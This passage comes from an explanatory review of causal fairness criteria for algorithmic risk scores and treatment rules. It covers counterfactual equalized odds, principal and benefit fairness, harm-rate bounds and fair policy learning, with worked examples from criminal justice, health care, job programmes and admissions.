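|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 43% | 39% | 24% | 42% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 36% | 53% | 41% |

The overall share of wrong predictions rose from 36% to 39%, or to about 40% if the method allowed no gap. That increase was small, but the false positive rates became similar mainly because the rate for white defendants rose by 18 points, while the rate for Black defendants fell by only 4. A white defendant with a low-risk rating could also be flagged as high-risk purely by chance, which would be hard to defend in court. The researchers present the example as an illustration and draw no firm conclusions about COMPAS. The data didn't record who was released before trial, so they counted anyone who left jail within three days as released, and they could adjust for only a few characteristics.

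The loss of accuracy can be larger. In a simulation, the most accurate possible predictor was wrong 24% of the time and had gaps of 23 and 40 points between the groups. Removing the gaps completely raised the error rate to 34%. They don't consider this increase substantial, but it means about 40% more mistakes.

The method can also produce a useless model. On the Allegheny data, the model flagged almost nobody when Mishler and colleagues counted a false positive as more than 1.5 times as bad as a false negative, and everybody when they counted a false negative as more than twice as bad as a false positive. Both results satisfy equalized odds because everyone gets the same prediction.

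They suggest building fairness into the training instead when an organisation can. *FADE* (Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) combines old and new predictors into a weighted sum, with weights chosen to balance accuracy against gaps in the counterfactual error rates. The method can generate thousands of candidate models quickly, so an organisation can see how much accuracy it would lose for each reduction in unfairness. On the COMPAS data, the method improved both fairness and accuracy. Both can improve because an existing tool may predict observed outcomes rather than Y(0), which a new model can then predict better.

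### Small and overlapping groups

A model can have similar error rates for women and men, and for Black and white patients, but still have a much higher error rate for Black women. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2022) compares counterfactual error rates across every combination of characteristics. It summarises the gaps between all pairs of groups by their average, maximum and variance. Suppose five groups have a false negative rate of 20% and a sixth has a rate of 50%. The maximum gap is 30 percentage points, but the average over the 15 pairs is only 10, which understates the problem for the sixth group.

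Wastvedt and colleagues use only untreated people in their main estimates and weight each one by 1/(1 − e(x)), so that they also represent similar people who got the treatment. These estimates are not doubly robust, which the researchers accept because hospitals often know how doctors chose whom to treat but have more trouble modelling the course of a disease.

Small groups will show gaps by chance alone, so the researchers shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the gaps. The "u-value" is the share of shuffles in which the real gap exceeds the shuffled one by more than a tolerated amount. Only a low u-value counts as evidence that the model is acceptable, so an inconclusive test doesn't count in the model's favour.

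A low u-value can still be misleading. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) provides Python software for these calculations and for a related test that uses no treatment variable. Souligne and Subbian applied that test to a model that predicted which glaucoma patients would have surgery within six months. The true positive rate was 78% for white women and 45% for white men, although it differed by only 8 points between Black and white patients overall. Yet the u-values were close to zero. Souligne and Subbian warn that this can happen when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome.

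Wastvedt and colleagues used their own method to audit a model that a health system in the American Midwest had used during the COVID-19 pandemic to help decide which patients to transfer to a specialised hospital. The audit covered 3,519 patients in six groups, defined by age (under 55, or 55 and over) and race (white, Black or other). The bad outcome was death or readmission within 30 days. With a tolerated gap of 10 points, the average and the maximum both indicated unfairness. Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients, with smaller differences by race within each age band. However, the health system had trained the model to predict intensive care, ventilation or death, so some of the gap may come from judging it on a different outcome.

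The "other" category combined Asian and American Indian patients, among others, so its results provide little information about any one group. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), the same researchers tried to separate these groups. This is difficult because a direct estimate of a group's false negative rate depends on its untreated members who had the bad outcome, especially the few whom the model missed. Black patients were 14% of the sample, but only 11 of them were false negatives.

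The new method starts from the rate for everyone and adjusts it:

$$\text{group's rate} = \text{overall rate} \times \frac{\text{group's share of the people the model missed}}{\text{group's share of everyone who would fare badly}}.$$

If a group makes up 5% of the people who would fare badly without treatment but 10% of those among them whom the model missed, its false negative rate is twice the overall rate. The analyst can estimate the overall rate from the whole sample, and the two shares from models that also use data from treated patients. The shares also depend on how likely a patient with given characteristics is to belong to each group, which the analyst can learn partly from other patients' records, even those without risk scores or outcomes.

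This extra precision also requires assuming that, given a patient's recorded characteristics, group membership gives no further information about Y(0). The assumption would be false if one group arrived at hospital sicker in ways the records missed. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates held up in simulations that violated the assumption, but an auditor should still be cautious, since unrecorded differences between groups are a common reason for an audit.

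They applied the method to 3,649 COVID-19 patients in five racial and ethnic groups. The estimate for Black patients became much more precise. The estimates for Asian and Hispanic patients differed substantially between the old and new methods, and the old estimates were based on fewer than ten false negatives per group. For the about 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the old method gave an implausible false negative rate of 100% and no confidence interval. The new method gave a more plausible rate, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 100%.

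The researchers also had records of 8,449 other patients from the same health system. Their procedure gives such records more weight the better they predict group membership in the main sample, and here the weight was only 0.4%. The gains therefore came almost entirely from the new formula and its extra assumption.

### High risk and benefit

A model can satisfy counterfactual equalized odds even if the treatment helps only one group. In the classroom where the tutor helps only boys, a perfect model of Y(0) has equal error rates for both sexes. But if the school offers the tutor to every student the model flags, the girls will gain nothing.

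Whether criteria based only on Y(0), the outcome without treatment, are enough depends on why the organisation uses the model. Mishler and colleagues note that child welfare workers must investigate whenever a child is in apparent danger, however likely intervening is to help, so Y(0) is the right quantity for that decision. A hospital with too few places on a care programme may also want to know whom the programme would help, and risk only weakly predicted who would benefit in the trials that Sharma and Wilder analysed. To judge whether a model identifies the people who would benefit in each group, an auditor needs criteria that also involve Y(1), the outcome with treatment.

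## Which fairness criteria ask who would actually benefit?

A course can change the outcome of only some of the people who take it. If the outcome is whether someone has a job a year later, Y(0) and Y(1) can combine in four ways:

| Without the course | With the course | Kind of person |
|---|---|---|
| No job | Job | Responder |
| Job | No job | Harmed by treatment |
| Job | Job | Non-responder |
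| No job | No job | Non-responder |

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, adapt the ordinary error rates to these categories. The true positive rate among responders is the share of a group's responders whom the rule treats:

$$TPR_a = P(Z = 1 \mid Y(1) > Y(0),\, A = a).$$

The true negative rate is the share of a group's non-responders whom the rule leaves untreated. When the treatment is a benefit, Kallus and Zhou worry more about a gap in the true positive rate, because people who need the treatment then miss out more often in one group than in another. A gap in the true negative rate means the office gives places to one group's non-responders more often. Those people may still value the course, but they take places that responders could have used.

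### What even a randomised trial leaves open

Suppose a very large randomised trial finds that 60% of people get a job if they take the course and 40% if they don't. At least two quite different populations fit this result:

| | Responders | Harmed | Job either way | No job either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody harmed | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| As many harmed as possible | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

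Responders could make up any share from 20% to 60%. More participants would make the trial's two percentages more precise but wouldn't narrow this range, because no participant can be observed both with and without the course.

The true positive rate is just as uncertain. Suppose the office has places for half of these people and gives them to whoever registered first. Suppose also that the trial found success rates of 60% with a place and 40% without one, among both early and late registrants. If 20% of the early registrants and 60% of the late ones are responders, then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, of responders get places. If the shares are the other way round, 75% do. Kallus and Zhou prove that trial data generally can't determine the rate in any group, or the gap between groups.

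### When treatment never harms anyone

The problem disappears if the treatment never harms anyone. The average effect among people with profile x, τ(x), then equals the share of them who are responders, and

$$TPR_a = \frac{E[\tau \mid A = a, Z = 1] \times P(Z = 1 \mid A = a)}{E[\tau \mid A = a]}.$$

The rate is the mean effect among the people selected from the group, times the share of the group selected, divided by the mean effect in the whole group.

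Suppose an office serves two groups of equal size and has places on a course for half of its jobseekers. In group A, half the people can drive. The course raises their chance of getting a job by 30 percentage points, and raises it by 10 points for the rest of the group. In group B, it raises the chance by 20 points for every recorded profile. The office knows these effects exactly and ranks people by them. It gives places first to the drivers in group A, then fills the remaining places with the half of group B who registered first.

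The office selects half of each group, and the mean effect is 0.2 in both. The true positive rates are

$$\text{group A: } \frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.2} = 75\%, \qquad \text{group B: } \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2} = 50\%.$$

A responder in group B is much more likely to miss out, even though the office made no estimation errors and gave both groups the same number of places. The gap arises because the office's records help identify the responders in group A but not in group B. Kallus and Zhou point out that an agency usually chooses which characteristics to use. A gap like this is therefore a reason to look for information that predicts who would respond in group B.

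### When some people are harmed

The assumption that nobody is harmed is plausible for some extra resources but doubtful for surgery. It can also fail for training courses. In Flanders, orientation training reduced time in work on average, so it must have harmed someone.

Kallus and Zhou calculate how far the rate could move if the treatment harmed up to a share h of the people with any given profile. Let s be the share of the group that the rule selects, and let τ₁ and τ₀ be the mean effects among the people it selects and the people it doesn't. The bounds are

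$$\frac{s\,\tau_1}{s\,\tau_1 + (1-s)(\tau_0 + h)} \;\le\; TPR_a \;\le\; \frac{s\,(\tau_1 + h)}{s\,(\tau_1 + h) + (1-s)\,\tau_0}.$$

The average effect is the share of responders minus the share harmed, so for a given average effect, each additional harmed person implies an additional responder. The lower bound assumes that the rule selects none of these extra responders, and the upper bound assumes that it selects all of them. If the outcome data rule out a share as large as h, the bounds use the largest possible share instead.

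If 40% of people in both groups would find work without the course, the bounds for the office are:

| Most people harmed in any profile | Rate, group A | Rate, group B | Gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 5% | 67–78% | 44–56% | 11 to 33 points |
| 10% | 60–80% | 40–60% | 0 to 40 points |
| No limit | 38–86% | 25–75% | −38 to 61 points |

If the course harms no more than 5% of people, group B's responders are definitely worse off, but if it could harm 10%, there may be no gap.

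### How many people might be harmed?

An auditor would therefore like evidence on the share of people harmed. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest range that the data allow:

$$E[\max(-\tau(X),\, 0)] \;\le\; \text{share harmed} \;\le\; E[\min(\mu_0(X),\; 1 - \mu_1(X))],$$

where μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) are the shares of people with profile x who have the good outcome without and with treatment. If a treatment lowers the success rate for some profile by 10 points, it must harm at least 10% of the people with that profile. It can't harm more people than would have done well without it, or more than do badly with it.

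Recorded characteristics can greatly narrow the range of possible values for the share of people a treatment harms. Suppose the success rate is 50% with or without treatment. With no other information, the treatment could harm anywhere from 0% to 50% of people. If recorded characteristics split people into two equal groups, one with a 5% chance of success and the other with a 95% chance, whether treated or not, the treatment can harm at most 5% of people. If treatment instead raises the success rate from 30% to 70% in one group and lowers it from 70% to 30% in the other, it harms at least 20% of people overall, although the average effect is zero.

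An analyst can bound the treatment harm rate without modeling every characteristic in full. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) sorts people into groups and calculates the bounds from those groups. The bounds range from crude ones that ignore characteristics to the narrowest ones, which use all of them.

The range can be wide even for an effective treatment. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) reanalyses a trial in which a treatment delivered through the arteries significantly improved recovery from stroke, measured on a disability scale. The share of patients who benefited could be anywhere from 16% to 79%, and the share harmed could be as high as 62%. If patients who would do well without the treatment also tend to do well with it, the lower bound on the share who benefited rises only to 22%, and the upper bound on the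 share harmed falls to 49%.

All of these calculations treat each person's two outcomes as fixed in advance. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) considers what happens if outcomes also depend on chance. For example, a patient might have a 70% chance of recovery without a drug and an 80% chance with it. If luck in one case is unrelated to luck in the other, she has a 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, chance of recovering only without the drug and a 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, chance of recovering only with it. The drug is a good choice for her, but whether she counts as a "responder" depends on chance. Measuring a gap among "responders" would then partly mean comparing people who would have been lucky with the drug and unlucky without it.

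### The French job-training study

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on a randomised trial of support for jobseekers in France. Their comparison covered about 7,950 people, of whom 3,385 were assigned to a publicly run programme and the rest to a control group. The programme raised the share who found work by an average of 2.3 percentage points. They estimated effects with a causal forest on half of the data, calculated the error rates on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 such splits.

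There was little or no gap in true positive rates by sex or nationality. The gap by age was as large as 10 points, with responders over 26 less likely to get a place than younger responders. True negative rates also differed, and among non-responders, men were more likely than women to get a place.

The small average effect makes these results fragile. If the programme harmed nobody, only about 2.3% of the participants were responders. If it harmed another 2.3%, the number of responders would double, and the data couldn't show who they were. The bounds allow for this uncertainty but not for sampling error.

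Kallus later used data from the same trial to estimate the share of people harmed, with a job within six months as the outcome. The data were compatible with no harm until the analysis included recorded characteristics, which put the lower bound on the share harmed by moving from standard support to the public programme, and its confidence interval, above zero. The assumption that treatment never harms anyone therefore seems false in this trial, and the wider bounds are the ones to rely on. The age gap is a good reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence of how much older responders would lose.

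### Errors in ranking across groups

An office may use predicted effects to rank people without fixing a cut-off in advance, for example because its branches have different numbers of places. Kallus and Zhou therefore also measure how often the ranking puts a non-responder from one group above a responder from another. Non-responders here include anyone harmed.

Assume again that the course in the office example harms nobody. About 44% of group A's non-responders can drive, so the ranking puts a non-responder from group A above a responder from group B about 44% of the time. The opposite mistake, putting a non-responder from group B above a responder from group A, happens only 25% of the time, because 25% of group A's responders can't drive.

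Checking a model's accuracy within each group can miss bias between groups. A model might rank people equally well within both groups but score everyone in one group too low. In the French data, the accuracy curves for younger and older people differed little, yet the model was clearly more likely to rank a young non-responder above an older responder than an older non-responder above a young responder.

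A high true positive rate doesn't guarantee that a group is well served either. Suppose employers discriminate so heavily against one group that a course helps almost none of its members get a job. If the office gives places to the few people the course would help, the group's true positive rate is 100%. Kallus and Zhou accept that the data can't settle whether a difference in effects is unjust. They contrast discrimination by employers with a case where one group prefers occupations in which people are out of work because they lack skills, not because they struggle to find vacancies.

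### Principal fairness

*Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) extends the comparison to all four categories of people, which statisticians call principal strata. Under principal fairness, people whom a decision would affect in the same way must have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group.

Their example is a judge who decides whether to detain people awaiting trial. The outcome is whether a person commits a new crime, and each group has 500 people:

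| Kind of person | New crime if released | New crime if detained | Number in group A | Number in group B | Share detained, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Safe | No | No | 150 | 200 | 20% |

The judge's decisions satisfy principal fairness but fail the ordinary criteria. Demographic parity fails because the judge detains 50% of group A and 44% of group B. Equalized odds fails because, among people who commit a new crime, the judge had detained 60% in group A and 50% in group B. Calibration fails because 60% of the detained people in group A commit a new crime, compared with 45% in group B. Counterfactual equalized odds, which groups people only by what they would do if released, also fails. Of those who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains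 66% in group A and 62% in group B, because a larger share of these people are dangerous in group A.

Imai and Jiang prove that if the four kinds of people are equally common in every group, principal fairness guarantees all three ordinary criteria. If detention also never causes a crime, principal fairness and the three criteria are equivalent. When the mix of people differs between groups, a decision-maker can satisfy principal fairness without satisfying the others, or the reverse. Counterfactual equalized odds is the special case of principal fairness in which everyone would have the same outcome under treatment, for instance if nobody could commit a crime while detained.

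Ignoring the protected attribute doesn't ensure principal fairness. In another of the paper's examples, one group tends to have higher values of a recorded characteristic, although each of the four kinds of people is equally common in both groups. Within each kind, a single cut-off on that characteristic selects 84% of this group and 36% of the other. Raising the cut-off for the first group so that it selects 36% of both satisfies principal fairness, but some people would then get a different decision if they belonged to the other group.

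Principal fairness permits harmful decisions if they are equally common in both groups. For example, the judge in the table detains half of the people in each group who would commit a crime only if detained. The criterion also depends on which outcome is considered, so a decision can be fair with respect to new crimes but unfair with respect to missed court dates.

### Principal fairness in courts and schools

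Measuring principal fairness requires the same kind of assumption as measuring the rate among responders. If the decision can change outcomes in only one direction and there is no unmeasured confounding, an analyst can estimate how common each category is and how often its members are selected.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used the idea to study a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff showed the score to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit, which made the assignment essentially random. In the first 1,891 cases, showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but it seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, which widened an existing gap between the sexes. It had little effect on racial differences. The researchers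 call the evidence suggestive, and only about a fifth of the people in the data were women.

In *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025) studied Dutch teachers, who recommend a secondary-school track for each pupil. Since a reform, a teacher may raise the recommendation if the pupil scores high enough on a standardised test. The researchers compared pupils who just reached the required score with pupils who missed it by one point. Anywhere from 4% to 68% of the pupils studied could be "helpable", meaning they would graduate from a higher track only if a teacher recommended it.

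Even so, the researchers could conclude that reaching the score raised the chance of a higher recommendation by at least 6 percentage points for helpable pupils and at least 7 points for pupils who would not complete the higher track. They estimated that access to the scores made recommendations fairer to immigrants and to pupils of low socioeconomic status. Researchers can still draw a useful conclusion from a wide range for the number of responders if they only need to know whether a change helps those responders.

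### Benefit fairness

Doctors can't tell which individual patients are responders. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, therefore propose a criterion based on τ(x), which doctors can estimate. Benefit fairness requires people with the same τ(x) to have the same chance of treatment in every group:

$$P(Z = 1 \mid \tau(X) = t,\, A = a) \text{ is the same for every group } a, \text{ at every level } t.$$

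Their procedure for a limited number of places is simple:

1. Estimate τ(x) for everyone, using the protected attribute as one of the inputs.
2. If there are enough places for everyone with a positive effect, treat them all.
3. Otherwise, find the cut-off at which the places run out and treat everyone above it.
4. If several people are exactly at the cut-off, draw lots among them, with the same chance of winning in every group.

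They prove that no other rule with the same number of places produces a better average outcome, so benefit fairness doesn't require accepting a worse one. The criterion can be applied without knowing who the responders are, and it still makes sense if outcomes depend partly on chance. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) applies the criterion to repeated decisions and shows that it removes the direct disparity between two groups when their benefits follow the same distribution.

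The weakness of benefit fairness is that it takes the institution's information as given. The employment office satisfies it while reaching 75% of the responders in group A and 50% in group B. If the office's estimates are too low for one group, a check that uses those estimates won't detect the error. The share of responders reached is harder to measure, but it can show that the records work less well for one group than another.

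### When the protected attribute changes the benefit

The criteria conflict most clearly when one group tends to gain more than another. In Plecko and Bareinboim's main example, a hospital can operate on half of its cancer patients, who are evenly split between men and women. Severity runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.67 for men and 0.33 for women. Surgery harms nobody and raises a patient's chance of surviving two years by a third of their severity, so a patient at 0.6 gains 20 percentage points.

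A benefit-fair hospital operates on everyone whose severity is above 0.5. This includes 75% of men and 25% of women, but 7/8 of the men whom surgery would save and only half of the women whom it would save. To operate on the same share of men and women whom surgery would save, the hospital would have to treat men with severity above about 0.65 and women with severity above about 0.35. Full principal fairness would also require equal surgery rates for men and women among patients whom surgery wouldn't affect.

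Plecko and Bareinboim's second criterion, causal benefit fairness, applies when the hospital considers the reason for the difference unfair. The hospital first works out how sex affects the benefit: directly, through something that sex influences, or through a background factor such as age. It then decides which of these routes are unfair, recalculates each patient's benefit without them, and applies benefit fairness to the adjusted figures.

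In the example, women have less severe cancer because regular screening catches it earlier. If the hospital considers this route unfair, it can assign each woman the severity of the man with the same rank among men. A woman in the middle of the women's range, whose severity is 0.29, then counts as 0.71, and the hospital operates on half of each sex. It can instead keep the actual benefits and use separate cut-offs to limit the gap between the sexes, say to 20 points.

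The results of the four rules follow from the example's formulas:

| Rule | Men treated | Women treated | Male responders treated | Female responders treated | Lives saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit fairness | 75% | 25% | 88% | 50% | 125 |
| Gap limited to 20 points | 60% | 40% | 75% | 69% | 122 |
| Equal rates among responders | 57% | 43% | 72% | 72% | 120 |
| Causal benefit fairness | 50% | 50% | 65% | 79% | 116 |

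Causal benefit fairness is hard to defend here. Under it, the hospital would operate on a woman with a severity of 0.3, who gains 10 points, instead of a man at 0.7, who gains 23, because screening had already helped her. The adjustment is more appealing when a group's measured benefit is low because of mistreatment, such as discrimination by employers. But adjusting the score doesn't make the course more useful to the people who get the extra places. The criterion also requires knowing what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group, which the other criteria don't.

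Plecko and Bareinboim also analysed 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston. Doctors put 10.6% of them on a ventilator within 48 hours. Men were about 2.2 percentage points more likely than women to get one, and women were less likely to get one at every level of predicted benefit. A benefit-fair rule with the same number of ventilators reduced the gap to 0.9 points. Removing the direct effect of sex on the predicted benefit reduced the gap to 0.7 points.

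This analysis defined benefit as the change in a patient's blood oxygen over the next few hours, and estimated it from sex, age and three measures of illness. Doctors at the bedside could see much more. If signs missing from the records led them to ventilate more men, then men and women with the same predicted benefit may have differed in true benefit.

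## Should fairness be required of the treatment rule instead, and what does that cost?

An institution can also require fairness of the treatment rule, either in how often it treats each group or in how each group fares under it. Comparing treatment rates only requires counting the people treated in each group, without estimating any treatment effects. Comparing outcomes requires estimating the average effect for each group, but the institution doesn't have to identify which people respond to treatment.

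### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, call these requirements action fairness and value fairness. A rule has action fairness if it treats the same share of every group and doesn't use the protected attribute as an input. Value fairness concerns a group's average outcome under the rule:

$$V_a = E[\,Z\,Y(1) + (1 - Z)\,Y(0) \mid A = a\,].$$

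The institution can cap the difference in value between groups ("envy-free" fairness), or it can choose the rule that gives the worst-off group the highest possible value ("max-min" fairness).

Suppose an employment office has 100 places on a course and serves two groups of 100 people each. Without the course, 50% of group A and 30% of group B would find work. The course raises that chance by 30 percentage points in group A and 20 in group B. The office knows nothing else about anyone.

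| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | A in work | B in work | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most jobs | 100 | 0 | 80% | 30% | 110 |
| Equal treatment rates | 50 | 50 | 65% | 40% | 105 |
| Equal gains | 40 | 60 | 62% | 42% | 104 |
| Equal outcomes | 0 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 100 |

Equal treatment leaves a gap of 25 points in employment. To close the gap, the office has to give every place to group B, and 10 fewer people find work than under the first rule. Max-min fairness leads to the same choice here only because places are scarce. If there were a place for everyone who would gain, the rule with the best average outcome would also be the best for each group. Frauen and colleagues prove that max-min fairness then does not change the rule unless the institution combines it with action fairness.

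Requiring equal treatment rates can also be absurd. Bearth and colleagues, who use this criterion themselves, give the example of courses in the local language, which would only keep native speakers out of work for longer.

### Learning fair rules from past decisions

Frauen and colleagues developed a method for records in which past decisions may have been discriminatory. A neural network first compresses each person's characteristics into a summary that helps predict the outcome. A second network is trained to predict the protected attribute from the summary, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. The method then searches for the best rule that uses only the summary, with a penalty for gaps between groups if the institution also wants value fairness. It can use doubly robust estimates to correct for who was treated in the past, but these still assume no unmeasured confounding.

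They tested it on 3,000 simulated lending cases. The table gives the average value under each rule, in the simulation's own units:

| Rule | Everyone | Worse-off group | Better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness | 1.01 | about 0 | 1.43 |
| Action fairness, smaller gap in value | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| Action fairness, max-min | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

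Action fairness alone eliminated almost all of the value for the worse-off group. Adding max-min fairness restored it but halved the value for the other group. The researchers describe the max-min rule as better for the worse-off group than no fairness requirement, but the group's values under the two are 0.73 and 0.74, and their own proof rules out an improvement.

The loss in value was much smaller in data on about 30,000 low-income adults in Oregon, where the rule decided who should get Medicaid in order to reduce medical costs. Action fairness lowered the estimated value by about 5% and cut the correlation between gender and the recommendation from 0.129 to 0.015. Men and women both did slightly worse, although the differences were not much larger than the variation between runs.

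Bearth and colleagues studied job programmes in Switzerland, using records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in 2003. They wanted assignments unrelated to sex and nationality, and a rule that caseworkers could read. They replaced each characteristic with the person's rank within their own group, so that a foreign woman who out-earned 60% of foreign women counted the same as a Swiss man who out-earned 60% of Swiss men. From these ranks they built a policy tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. They then converted its cut-offs back into years and francs, which gave each group different cut-offs.

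The last column below shows how strongly the assigned programme was related to sex and nationality, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Rule | Months in work, out of 31 | Association with group |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best predicted programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
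| Tree without them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with fairness adjustments | 17.88 | 0.077 |

Caseworkers had limited places and put only 25.5% of people in a programme, while every learned rule put everyone in one, so these results don't show that a fair algorithm beats caseworkers by more than three months. The adjusted tree's assignments were also slightly less fair than the caseworkers'. Requiring fairness worsened outcomes very little in this study because targeting had almost no benefit to lose, as sending everyone on a computer course came within 0.3 months of the best rule. It could worsen outcomes much more in an office with few places.

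Some people can also lose out even when the average is unchanged. Under the adjusted tree, about 5% of people lost an average of one to two months of work compared with the tree that ignored sex and nationality, and another 5% gained about as much. Both groups were older and had earned less than the rest. An office also cannot rely on leaving out the protected attributes to reduce the association. Doing so reduced it in this analysis, but increased it when the researchers counted only work in later periods.

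*FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) extends action fairness to several treatments. Its measure of unfairness is half the sum of the absolute differences between two groups' treatment shares. If 50%, 30% and 20% of men get treatments A, B and C, and 30%, 30% and 40% of women do, the measure is 20 percentage points, which is the share of women who would have to switch treatments for the groups to match. The method trains one network to choose good treatments and hide the protected attribute in one stage instead of two.

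In a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the rule with the most website visits had an unfairness of 50 points. Adding the fairness constraint reduced this to 5 points, while the share of customers who visited fell only from 18.4% to 18.3%. The "protected" attribute was whether a customer had recently bought women's merchandise, so this is more a test of the method than of fairness. The other experiment compared four combinations of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients, and the protected attribute was whether the patient lived in a rich country. The fair rule had an unfairness of 4 points and the best estimated result, with 38.4% of patients alive and independent after six months, compared with 37.3% to 38.2% for the other methods. A constraint can't improve on the best possible rule, so the unconstrained methods had probably fitted noise rather than real differences between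 patients.

### When a rule can be fair in both ways

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, ask when a single rule can be fair in both its decisions (action fairness) and its results. Both requirements compare people with the same recorded characteristics. For example, a man and a woman with the same profile must have the same chance of treatment and the same expected outcome. This version of action fairness allows treatment rates to differ between men and women, because the two groups may have different profiles.

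For people with a given profile, let g₁ be the gap in expected outcome between women and men if everyone is treated, and g₀ the gap if nobody is. If the rule treats a share p of both, the remaining gap is

$$p\,g_1 + (1-p)\,g_0.$$

No value of p makes this zero if the same group does worse both with and without treatment, as group B does in the employment office example. If women with some profile are instead 10 points less likely than men to find work without a course but 5 points more likely with it, treating two-thirds of both groups closes the gap. Bian and colleagues prove that a rule fair in both ways exists only if the gaps with and without treatment never have the same sign for any profile, and that there is essentially only one such rule. That rule may be unattractive, because even if the course helped everyone and had room for all, the office would have to turn away a third of the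 people with this profile to keep the two groups' employment rates equal.

When no such rule exists, their method looks for rules where reducing either kind of unfairness would increase the other, and picks the one with the best average result. They tested it on 335 students who had applied to an entrepreneurship programme, about half of whom could be admitted. Under the best unconstrained rule, an estimated 23% would work in start-ups, but admission would depend on sex for roughly two-thirds of profiles. Their rule cut the measure of unequal admission from 0.68 to 0.09 and the measure of unequal outcomes from 0.12 to 0.06, with 22% in start-ups. A rival method's rule was fairer on both measures, at 0 and 0.02, but only 15% of students would have worked in start-ups. The new method probably kept the better result because it allows some slack in its search for the fairest rules.

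### If the person had belonged to another group

Bian and colleagues illustrate counterfactual fairness in the protected attribute with a hypothetical woman who scored 59 on a test but would have scored 50 had she been a man. Under this criterion, a college must give her the same chance of admission as it would have given her as a man with a score of 50.

To calculate such scores, they assume that belonging to the other group would shift everyone's score by the difference between the group averages. Under that assumption, a college can satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting separate cut-offs for each group that differ by that amount.

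A college may have to admit applicants by lottery if each applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance she would have had in the other racial group. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college that knows only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects scores differently for different people, so an applicant with any given score might have had any other score as a member of the other group. The applicant with the best chance of admission must therefore have a chance equal to the average across all the scores she might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that same chance. The same argument in the other direction covers her own group, so the college has to admit everyone with the same probability. If it also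 knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

Whether counterfactual fairness gives a workable rule or a lottery therefore depends on which of these assumptions holds. We can't tell from records, because nobody has a score as a member of both groups. Nilforoshan and colleagues think a constant shift would be the exception in practice, which seems right for an effect as complicated as that of race on education.

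### The objection that everyone could do better

Nilforoshan and colleagues also make a broader objection, based on a simulation of 100,000 applicants to a college with a fixed number of places. Everyone with a stake in admissions wants more graduates, and some also want more students from an underrepresented group. A rule is "strongly Pareto dominated" if all of these people would prefer some other rule that the college could adopt. In the simulation, the best rule under every causal fairness criterion they tested was strongly Pareto dominated. The college could have had both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group.

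They prove that the same holds in almost every population for counterfactual fairness, its variants that block only some causal paths, counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness. An efficient rule ranks the applicants in each group and admits those above a cut-off for that group. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate if admitted. With a fixed number of places, this requirement determines both cut-offs. The criterion also requires equal rates among people who wouldn't graduate, which the same cut-offs will achieve only by coincidence.

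To meet both requirements, the college has to abandon cut-offs and reject some applicants while admitting weaker ones from the same group. Admitting the stronger applicants instead would produce more graduates without changing the mix of groups. The college could then give up a little of this gain to admit more students from the underrepresented group.

The theorem assumes that the people with a stake agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree only about how much weight to give one group relative to another. The theorem also assumes that the value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly, without large clusters of applicants at the same value.

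Equal treatment rates can avoid the objection, because an institution can achieve them with a separate cut-off for each group. In the employment office example, every rule in the table is efficient, since neither group can do better without the other doing worse. This no longer holds if achieving equal rates means treating people whom the treatment harms, as it would in Kim and Zubizarreta's simulation. Frauen's version of action fairness also rules out separate cut-offs, because the rule can't use the protected attribute. That may be why both men and women did slightly worse in the Medicaid data.

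### Choosing the fairest efficient rule

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, put efficiency first. They find all the rules under which neither group can do better without the other doing worse, and then choose the fairest of these by whatever measure the institution prefers. To find the efficient rules, they maximise

$$\alpha\,W_1 + (1-\alpha)\,W_0$$

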